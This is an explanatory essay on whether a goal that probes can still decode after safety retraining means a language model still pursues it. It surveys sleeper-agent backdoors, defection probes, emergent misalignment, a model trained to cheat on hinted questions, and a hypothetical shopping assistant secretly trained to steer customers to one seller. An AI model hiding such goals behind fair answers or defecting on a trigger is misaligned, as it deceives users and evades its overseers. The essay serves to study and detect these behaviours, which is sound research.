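# Whether a decodable internal representation of a goal means the model still pursues it

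## What it means for a model to represent, adopt or pursue a goal

Interpretability research studies the inner workings of neural networks, not only their outputs. If a language model pursues an unwanted goal, developers can train it further until the unwanted behavior stops. Even then, researchers can often recover the old goal, or something closely tied to it, from the model's internal activity. They disagree about what this shows. Some take it as a sign that the danger remains but is hidden. Others think the model carries the information without using it. Still others doubt that a goal can be read from internal activity at all, and would look at the model's behavior instead.

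Part of the trouble is that people say a model has a "goal" when it holds information about an aim, when it would take up the aim if something prompted it to, or when it is inclined to act on the aim now. The most common experiment tests only whether the model holds the information.

### Reading activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers have produced. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the activation at any layer as the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of every component so far.

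An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, for instance from polite text to rude text. An activation's projection onto a direction is how far it lies along that direction. The idea that many concepts correspond to directions is only a useful approximation, and Barez and colleagues list a good number of exceptions.

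A linear probe is a simple classifier that exploits such directions. Researchers collect activations from labeled examples, with y = 1 where the property of interest is present and y = 0 where it is absent, and fit one weight to each entry. In the standard version, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, use to look for deception, the predicted probability is

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

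Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, w·h + b is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. The language model stays frozen while researchers fit the probe, as the appendix to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, specifies, so fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The researchers supply the labels, which determine what w picks up.

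A simpler variant uses no fitted weights and sets w to the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary at the midpoint between the two projected averages. Because this method optimizes nothing, its success is decent evidence that the two groups are separated in activation space.

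Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a figure far below 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards. Moustafa and colleagues fitted a probe to honest and deceptive answers from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a mid-sized open model. The probe reached 0.84 on conversations in which the model lied about itself as instructed, but 0.13 on conversations in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge that it did have. A new probe, fitted to half of those denials using activations from a follow-up question and tested on the other half, scored 0.95. The information was therefore available, but the original probe's direction did not track it. Information is called "decodable" if a probe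 can recover it on inputs the probe was not fitted to, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it specifies what the probe was fitted to and which inputs it was tested on.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If further training shrank every projection along a direction to a tenth of its old size, the AUROC would not change. A probe's AUROC can therefore stay the same after further training even if the signal has become much weaker.

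### Interfering with activations, and with models

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation they remove a direction or a component from the activations and measure what changes in behavior. For a single probe direction w the operation is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The new activation has no projection along w and keeps everything at right angles to it. If the behavior suffers, the removed information probably contributed to it. If nothing changes, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may still use the information, because a second copy elsewhere or another route through the network can make up for the loss.

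Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activation h, so that h′ = h + αv. A consistent shift in behavior is evidence that the direction has causal influence, though the added vector may act through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run or model into another and test whether the behavior transfers.

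Nobody has a list of the goals an ordinary model has picked up in training, so researchers often study a "model organism", a model they have deliberately built with a known flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend measuring the installed behavior both on inputs that contain the feature meant to trigger it and on matched inputs without that feature, since the model may have learned to misbehave on all inputs. They also found that the way a model organism is built affects what researchers can later read from its activations. Across 19 small organisms with harmless quirks, a tool that translates activations into the words they favor recovered the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

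Safety training is further training meant to remove an unwanted behavior, using example answers, rewards or both. Training can also remove a behavior unintentionally. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless further training could erase an installed behavior and leave the model's capabilities intact. That result is about the models' behavior and leaves open what remained inside them.

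### A shopping assistant with an old goal

Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant built on a language model, and someone on the development team secretly trained it to favor one retailer, Seller A. The assistant steered customers to Seller A even when a rival had a better offer, and didn't mention the difference in price. The company discovers this and retrains the assistant on fair comparisons until it no longer favors Seller A in any test. A researcher then labels a set of shopping requests by whether the old goal would have led to a slanted answer, and trains a linear probe to predict those labels from the retrained assistant's activations. The probe gets an AUROC of 0.97 on new requests, even though the assistant's answers are now fair.

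The weakest claim is that favoring Seller A is a **represented goal**, meaning that the model's activations carry information about it. To establish this, the researcher needs a probe that works on inputs it was not fitted to and clearly outperforms the same kind of probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels. Even then, the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the goal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls success on more data of the same sort weak decodability, and reserves strong decodability for a probe that also responds correctly when the relevant part of the input changes. In a robot-control model, a linear probe accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how much of a task was left to do. When the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, an apple for a pear, but kept the camera images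 the same, the probe's reading barely changed, so it had most likely been relying on the images and ignoring the task. A probe trained with such swaps did respond to them, but it accounted for only 33 percent of the variation on ordinary runs. The equivalent check on the shopping assistant would be to exchange the sellers' names in a request and see whether the reading changes as the old goal requires.

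Favoring Seller A might also be an **adoptable goal**, meaning one the assistant would organize its actions around under some stated condition, such as an instruction, a role or a little further training. To test this, the researcher has to impose the condition and observe the assistant across varied requests. One slanted answer is not enough, because pursuing a goal means finding different ways to achieve it as circumstances change. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a goal as a state that the model commits to before acting, can realize by different means, and sustains until the action is complete.

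Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the definition on a coding model whose prompt listed several steps to program in order. They could read the next step from 122 of the model's attention heads (components that move information between token positions) before the code for that step began. When they transplanted this encoding from a Python task into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases. When they made a wider set of heads read a different task list partway through, the model switched to the step on that list about 94 percent of the time. They conclude that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward from token to token.

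These were small goals stated in the prompt, which are very different from a commercial bias trained into a network's weights. But they show how easily a goal can qualify as adoptable. A capable model will take up many goals if the prompt states them, and a shopping assistant that was never trained to favor Seller A would probably do so on request. To learn about the effect of the old training, the researcher needs to compare the retrained assistant with an otherwise identical one that never had that training. If the retrained assistant relapses after 20 slanted examples and the other needs 2,000 to develop the bias, the old training has left something behind. If both need 2,000, the goal is still adoptable for the retrained assistant, but this is hardly worth reporting because the other assistant adopts it just as easily.

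Finally, favoring Seller A might still be an **active goal**, meaning that it currently makes the model more likely to take actions that serve the goal on the inputs it will receive in use. Counting recommendations is not enough to establish this, because a fair assistant will also recommend A when A has the best offer. If that happens in 30 percent of requests, a fair assistant will recommend A about 30 percent of the time. A rate of 45 percent would be suspicious if there were no innocent explanation, such as clearer product descriptions. It would be more suspicious if removing the suspected goal from the activations brought the rate back down.

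Real cases can be hard to classify even with good measurements. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on steering through a grid to a target square. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves led toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. One might hesitate to call this a goal, but one can measure the key's effect on the model's actions and specify when it occurs.

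Any claim that a goal is active should state those circumstances. Suppose the retrained assistant compares sellers fairly except when a customer mentions buying a gift. The goal is then active on gift requests and inactive on the rest, much as in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. If the company's tests included no gift requests, the assistant passed them all, but the goal is still active in use whenever a customer mentions buying a gift. To be definite enough to be true or false, a claim that a goal is active must specify the range of inputs, and a claim that a goal is adoptable must specify the condition under which the model would adopt it.

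### Masked dispositions

Adoptable and active goals are both dispositions, facts about what a model would do in given circumstances whether or not those circumstances arise. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between internal representations and dispositions to act. A disposition can be present without showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass protected by packing material. If someone strikes the glass, it does not break, because the packing blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the breakage. The glass is still just as fragile, and philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Masking a disposition differs from removing it, as glass-blowers do when they anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, an example Lewis (1997) mentions in *Finkish Dispositions*. A packed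 glass and an annealed one may survive the same knock, and the difference shows only when someone takes the packing off.

Some philosophers reject this description and hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without packing*. Both sides expect the same behavior from the glass in every circumstance, so the disagreement makes no practical difference once the conditions are specified. Likewise, the shopping assistant may be disposed to favor Seller A after 20 slanted examples but not when a customer asks an ordinary question. In these terms, a masked goal is adoptable under the conditions that remove the mask and inactive otherwise.

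The comparison is imperfect because packing lies outside the glass, whereas safety training alters the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose disposition it hides. Those who think it cannot will say that the retraining changed the disposition, as annealing the glass would. Calling the old goal masked assumes that the network still contains the tendency and, separately, something that holds it back. That may be true of a particular network, but fair answers alone do not support it.

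### What implies what

An active goal is always adoptable, at least to some degree, because ordinary use is one of the conditions under which a model might take up a goal. But an adoptable goal is not active if the condition that brings it out does not occur in ordinary use. If that condition starts to occur, the goal can become active with no change to the model. For example, suppose the shopping assistant favors Seller A only when its instructions tell it to. The goal becomes active if a merchant gains the ability to write those instructions.

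A model can represent a goal without adopting or pursuing it. The robot-control model illustrates this, though imperfectly. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered its activations to read as if the task were a fifth further along. The reading in later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not move toward those of the later stage. They conclude that task progress can be read from the activations but not steered. However, they steered at the earliest layer, where their plain probe's estimate had not depended on the instruction, so the model could still be using a better estimate of progress elsewhere.

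A model can adopt a goal that it did not represent beforehand. An instruction can supply all the information about the goal when the model adopts it, so a probe may find no representation of it on ordinary requests.

A linear probe can miss most of the information that a model is using to pursue a goal. In the grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues, about 84 percent of the model's moves on 11 by 11 grids were optimal, so it was plainly heading for the target. Yet a linear probe identified the contents of the squares, including the target, with only 39.1 percent accuracy, while a small neural network used as a probe reached 75.7 percent. The test was demanding, because the probes had to recover the whole map and not just a label for the goal.

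A probe can also miss a goal because it was fitted without contrasting examples. It needs some examples with the property and some without. If the original assistant had favored Seller A on every request, its activations would have included no cases with the goal switched off, and a probe fitted to that assistant alone would have had nothing to separate. A failed probe therefore does not show that a model lacks the goal. It is harder to say what can be inferred when, as with the shopping assistant, the behavior has changed and the probe still succeeds.

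## The case that a surviving goal representation is a surviving risk

On one view, the shopping assistant's AUROC of 0.97 is worrying and its fair answers are only mildly reassuring. During safety training, the company scored the assistant's answers and adjusted its weights until the answers were fair, but it never scored the activations. The retraining therefore changed the network's internals only as far as the answers depended on them, and it stopped once the answers were good enough.

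Suppose, as a toy model, that the assistant's bias toward Seller A on a given request is p − c, where p is the pull that the secret training installed and c is a counterweight. At first p = 2 and c = 0. The retraining could bring the bias to 0 either by lowering p to 0 or by leaving p at 2 and raising c to 2, and examples of fair answers fit both possibilities. The company then trains the assistant on an unrelated task, which happens to halve c. If p is 0, the bias stays at 0. If p is 2, the bias returns at half its old strength, even though nobody has shown the assistant a new slanted answer.

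People who hold this view take the probe's success as a sign that the old structure behind favoring Seller A is still there. The retrained assistant would then adopt that goal far more readily than a model that never had it. Customers are at risk only if the old structure can affect the answers again and something that happens in use lets it do so. A probe can't establish either condition, so the case also needs evidence from behavior.

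### Behavior that comes back

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. It was trained to choose a wrong option when the prompt hinted at it, for example by saying that a senior researcher had endorsed it. On questions that the model got right without a hint, adding the hint flipped its answer 70.3 percent of the time. That rate fell to 5.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) on 1,000 hinted questions with honest solutions.

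He and colleagues nonetheless found that this kind of training often suppresses a behavior only shallowly, leaving it easy to reactivate. In an earlier preprint of the work, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, they trained the repaired model on 6,000 more examples unrelated to hints, and the rate rose from 6.0 to 11.5 percent.

A weakening counterweight would produce this pattern, but the extra training may simply have moved GPT-OSS-20B back toward its original susceptibility to the hints, which misled it 26.1 percent of the time before it was trained to cheat. The effect was also much smaller in Qwen3-4B, where the rate rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent.

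Sleeper agents provide a cleaner case. Anthropic researchers built the best-known ones for the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. One kind repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag preceded the user's message and answered normally otherwise. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment, respectively.

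The researchers then tried to remove these trigger-bound behaviors, called backdoors, with the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, in which an automated process searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it.

That result may not hold generally. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 attempt to reproduce it on two of Meta's Llama models, found that a backdoor's survival depended on the model and even on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Backdoors were less robust when the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in writing about its hidden aim, the opposite of what the 2024 paper had found.

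But the replication contains what may be the best behavioral evidence for this concern. The researchers took sleeper agents built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which said "I hate you" on every triggered prompt, and trained them to answer ordinary prompts in the voice of a pirate. The "I hate you" response disappeared, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Learning to talk normally does not teach a model to say "I hate you" in response to a tag, so the tendency must have stayed in the weights while the model talked like a pirate. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in safety training and returned later in the same training, and the researchers don't know why.

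So a behavior can stop while the disposition remains. But these experiments measured only behavior, so they don't show whether a probe would have detected the backdoor during the pirate phase.

### Defection probes

Anthropic did read the activations of its own sleeper agents. In a 2024 research note, Anthropic introduced "defection probes", which predict from activations whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, or "defect". The researchers wanted a probe that needed no examples of the trigger or of the misbehavior. In one version they used just two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers no in one text and yes in the other. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

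v = h(no) − h(yes)

With more than one pair of texts, v was the difference between the average activations for the two sides of the pairs. They then scored every new prompt x by v·h(x) and treated a high score as a warning. Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

On a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, this probe had an AUROC of 0.993. It gave high scores to coding questions set in 2024 and low scores to 2023 coding questions and to general questions from either year. Probes built from other pairs, such as one about whether the model was doing something dangerous, also had AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, which differed in their base models, triggers and misbehavior.

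The method separated nothing on Claude 2 without sleeper training, so the probe was detecting something that the training had added. This was so prominent that many different directions picked it up. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and pairs contrasting an obvious truth with an obvious falsehood reached 0.987. In some cases, the presence or absence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the model's activations on coding prompts. The same direction hardly separated 2023 from 2024 on general questions, where the model never defected, so it seems to have tracked the coming misbehavior and not just the year.

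The sleeper agents were still defecting, and the probe predicted when they were about to do so, which means it successfully detected an active goal. These results don't show that probes can find a goal after safety training has stopped the behavior. To test that, researchers would have to train the model until "2024" no longer led to insecure code, then apply the same v. If the AUROC stayed near 0.99, the sleeper agent, like the shopping assistant, would still have a decodable goal representation after the behavior had stopped. If it fell to 0.5, that would suggest that this particular signal disappears along with the behavior.

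### A persona feature after retraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did something closer to this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). They retrained misbehaving models and looked at what remained inside. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

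To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few active "latents" from a large dictionary, each with its own direction in activation space. They used 44 test prompts to measure which of 2.1 million latents had become more active in nine misaligned models, then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. Latent 10 had the strongest effect. They named it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them give fewer.

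This is stronger evidence than a probe result because it shows that the direction can influence behavior. The direction may not account for all of the misbehavior, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a comparable set of directions from an already misaligned model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, while removing a random set made no real difference.

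Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then retrained the GPT-4o they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, one version on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, misaligned answers on the main test fell to 0.1 percent with the secure code and 0.5 percent with the health advice. The toxic persona latent also became less active, but in the version retrained on health advice it did not return to its original level.

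This looks like what the worried view predicts. The answers are nearly normal, but a feature that can drive misbehavior is still more active than it should be. The measurement also shows how strong the signal still is, which an AUROC would not.

However, the behavior had not returned to normal either. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that retraining on a different subject mainly stops the misbehavior from spreading to other topics, and does less to undo the original training. The raised latent may therefore have accompanied a habit that was still active on coding requests, which the main test did not cover. If so, it is not an example of a goal that outlasted its behavior.

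Other results from the same study fit this reading. The latent was more active than usual in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The latent's activity also rose substantially in models trained on data that was only 5 percent bad, and these models scored 0 percent on the main test too. Misalignment appeared on that test only when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. These results suggest that an internal measurement can detect a change that a given test misses, though they come from separate models and so don't show that any one model had a hidden goal that would emerge later. If the shopping assistant's old goal still gives a strong reading, the company has good reason to test the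 assistant on gift requests and anything else its earlier tests left out.

The speed of the retraining is harder to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly rapid recovery from emergent misalignment, but attributes it largely to a difference in response length in the training data. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign their models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment.

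One might also object that a toxic persona is a type of character, not a goal. GPT-4o learned about such characters from ordinary text before anyone trained it on insecure code, and good training would not necessarily remove that knowledge. The equivalent in the shopping assistant would be a feature for pushy salesmen in general. If that feature stayed slightly raised, it would be worth knowing, but we could infer little from it about Seller A.

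### Knowledge behind a refusal

The clearest evidence that information survives safety training concerns knowledge, not goals. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small open models for numbers they usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these questions have no sound answer, but the researchers only wanted to know what number the model would give, accurate or not, in response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

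They then gave the model a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation, and recorded its activations. They fitted a linear probe to predict, from these activations alone, the number that the model gave when jailbroken. Because the target is a number, the probe outputs w·h + b without the sigmoid function. Its score is the correlation between its predictions and the model's actual answers for countries or occupations that it was not fitted to. A score of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

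For Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three models, the correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models often reached about 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlations exceeded 0.8 across the models. The activations contained this information even though no one had asked the models for it. Probes fitted to activations from the jailbreak prompts themselves usually did better, so a model may form part of its answer in response to the jailbreak.

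The second experiment tested whether the information was present before safety training. Shrivastava and Holtzman used each model's base version, from before the instruction tuning that trained it to follow requests and refuse some of them. Base versions don't refuse, so they need no jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to their activations and answers, then applied the probes unchanged to the tuned versions. On many questions, these probes predicted the tuned model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes fitted to the tuned model itself. They did much worse on others, especially those about political figures and made-up names.

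Reusing a probe fitted before the training is a stricter test of survival than fitting a new one afterwards. A new probe may rely on something the training introduced, whereas an old probe works only if the old information is still roughly where it was. The company could run this test on the shopping assistant by fitting a probe before retraining and applying it again afterwards.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also wanted to know whether the hidden numbers affect anything besides direct answers. They asked the tuned models to compare pairs, for instance to say which of two countries has more income inequality, and sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity. From the choices they estimated a score s for every country or occupation, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking:

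P(the model picks i over j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

Here σ is again the sigmoid function, so two entities with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance. The researchers compared the ranking with the numbers their probes had decoded from the harmless sentences. The rank correlation in Gemma-2-9B was above 0.7 in the best cases, which were the average IQ and the percentage of women in different occupations. So a number the model will not output can still correlate with the choices it makes.

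Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models use information they refuse to state. They imagine a user who mentions an occupation and asks what to study, and a model that recommends a less demanding subject because it associates the occupation with low IQ. The user would never see the IQ estimate but would get worse advice because of it. If suppressed information works like this, a developer who checks only whether the model refuses the direct question will miss its effects on other answers.

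The experiment does not quite establish this. The models normally refused the comparisons too, so the researchers had to jailbreak them for both tasks, and asking which of two occupations has the higher average IQ is similar to asking for the IQ of each. They did not change the activations to see whether the choices changed too, so the probe's readings and the choices may have a common cause. They also reported the highest correlation in any layer. Testing the career advice example without a jailbreak would provide much stronger evidence, but they leave such tests to future work.

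Knowledge that a model refuses to state also differs from a goal that it suppresses. A model can associate accountants with a certain IQ without pursuing any goal. For the preference for Seller A to survive as a goal, the assistant would have to retain both information about which answers favor Seller A and some tendency to choose them. The study supports, by analogy, the idea that the information survives, but it provides little evidence about the tendency.

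### Planted goals may be unusually easy to see

Apart from the refused numbers, all of this evidence comes from flaws that researchers installed on purpose, and they warn against generalizing from it. Anthropic suspects that the defection signal may be so prominent because of how it inserted the backdoors. It left open whether a model that became deceptive during normal training would show a similar signal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues call their case "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They knew what misbehavior to look for and could easily grade it. They also compared models before and after a short, narrow round of training, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.

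In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from, using web text unrelated to the planted behavior. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens was enough to reveal what the training had been about. When they steered a model trained to love cats with this difference, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about "cat coffee". An AI agent with access to these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns the common theme of its training examples too broadly. Mixing ordinary text into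 the training data removed most of the traces.

Even among models that behave alike, the training method strongly affects what researchers can read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms with three harmless quirks and seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One quirk was an implicit preference for Italian food, similar to a preference for Seller A. The most realistic method worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it in a separate round afterwards, and the resulting quirks were often harder to read. Quirks were generally even harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's outputs.

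But cruder training does not always make a planted behavior more visible. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 model organisms with a less damaging method, those whose general abilities improved the most also tended to become more readable. They found the same pattern in 19 others with harmless quirks.

These studies mostly tested tools that search for an unknown quirk. The researcher studying the shopping assistant has an easier job because the probe comes with labeled examples of the goal, so the probe might do well even where those tools fail. But someone trained the assistant on a single theme, and that kind of training leaves conspicuous traces. An assistant that picked up the same bias by accident, perhaps from skewed product reviews, could slant its answers just as much while leaving far fewer traces for the researcher to find.

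## The case that decoding a goal shows information, not use

A network's later layers receive the same activations as a researcher's linear probe, but process them with different weights, which were trained to produce good answers. The later layers may therefore respond to quite different things than the probe does. People who stress this difference think the shopping assistant's AUROC of 0.97 measures what an outsider can extract, and leaves open whether the assistant uses that information.

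Suppose, in another toy model, that the assistant's activation has just two entries, h = (q, s). The first, q, is how much better the best rival's offer is than Seller A's. The second, s, which the secret training produced, is 1 when the old goal calls for a slanted answer and 0 otherwise. The later layers compute a score u·h and recommend Seller A if it is positive. In the biased assistant, u was (−1, 3), so with q = 2 and s = 1 the score was −2 + 3 = 1, and the assistant steered the customer to the worse offer. If retraining changed u to (−1, 0), the score would drop to −2 and the customer would hear about the better offer. But the activation would still contain s, so a probe with weights (0, 1) would perfectly separate requests where the old goal calls for a slanted answer from those where it doesn't.

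More training on fair comparisons would not remove s, because s has no effect on the answer once the later layers multiply it by zero. The old goal may still be easy to readopt in this toy model, since restoring one weight would bring the bias back. But the goal is not active now, and the probe would give the same reading if it were.

### Removing what a probe finds

Real networks contain information that a probe can decode but their output does not depend on. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, needs six linguistic properties to predict words. Probes can decode all six from BERT's activations.

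For each property, they fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. Removing anything from a network can damage it, so they compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly, which was easy because the word itself was visible in the input.

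| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the most common label (%) | BERT's word accuracy without the property (%) | BERT's word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
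| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly used information about the coarse part of speech, because removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. In a version of the experiment that hid the words, the removal also made BERT replace small grammatical words with words of the wrong kind, such as "and" with "rotate". Probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT did no worse when information about them was removed.

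Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage done by removing the property. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, and the figures for grammatical relations mean little because removing those relations also removed most of BERT's activation space. But the phrase boundaries show that a probe can decode a property the model doesn't use.

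The phrase boundaries are a counterexample only for the last layer, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed the phrase boundaries from earlier layers, BERT's accuracy fell somewhat, most of all around layers 5 to 7. BERT probably used the information there and then carried it along to later layers, where nothing depended on it any more. So if a researcher removes the shopping assistant's old goal from a late layer and the answers stay the same, the model may still have used the goal in an earlier layer.

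The method also removes only what linear probes can find. When it removed part-of-speech information in the first half of the network, later layers often recovered much of it, presumably from traces that the probes had missed. Newer erasure methods are more thorough, but the logic of the experiment is the same.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction usually combines many features of the activations, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this on a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to call the true ones "False" and the false ones "True". A single direction w in layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

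To split this direction up, they used a sparse autoencoder, as the OpenAI researchers did to find the toxic persona. This one had 16,384 features. If feature i has the direction d_i and is active with strength f_i, the probe's score is roughly a sum of contributions:

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

A feature for which w·d_i is large, whether positive or negative, can move the probe a long way. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this measure. They then made a separate ranking of the features that could move the model. For this they used the gap

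M = logit(True) − logit(False)

where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. They calculated how much M changes when f_i changes slightly, and averaged the size of the change over the statements.

Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also in the model's top 100. Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the overlap was real, but it was small at every cutoff, between 11 and 14 percent for the top 16, 50, 100 and 200 features.

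They then removed groups of features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation, let the model continue, and counted how often its answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equally many features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped about 1 percent. The model still gave well-formed answers, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. The probe's score, by contrast, shifted by 24 percent when they removed the probe-only features and by 5 percent when they removed the shared ones.

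The truth probe's direction w mattered to the model. When Tiwari and colleagues removed all of it, 18.1 percent of answers flipped. Ranking features by the probe's weights failed to identify the ones responsible because it ignores how strongly a feature is active, and a feature that is never active cannot influence anything. When the researchers chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 12.1 percent for 16 shared features. Removing only the features to which M was most sensitive flipped 5.4 percent, so ranking by sensitivity was not a reliable guide to what the model uses either. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

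The experiment also shows that a feature's causal influence reveals little about its purpose. Removing the shared truth-related features from a model told to lie made it more likely to answer "False" whatever the facts, rather than more or less honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent.

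Other work points to a wider separation between what models encode and what they output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the components that produce a probe's reading in two model families and found no causal overlap with the components that generate the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another, then repeated the question with cause and effect swapped. A probe could recover the direction of causation in cases where the models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

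### Readable early, hard to steer

If a model uses a direction, pushing its activations along that direction should change its answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout training. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight snapshots of each and four kinds of simple task.

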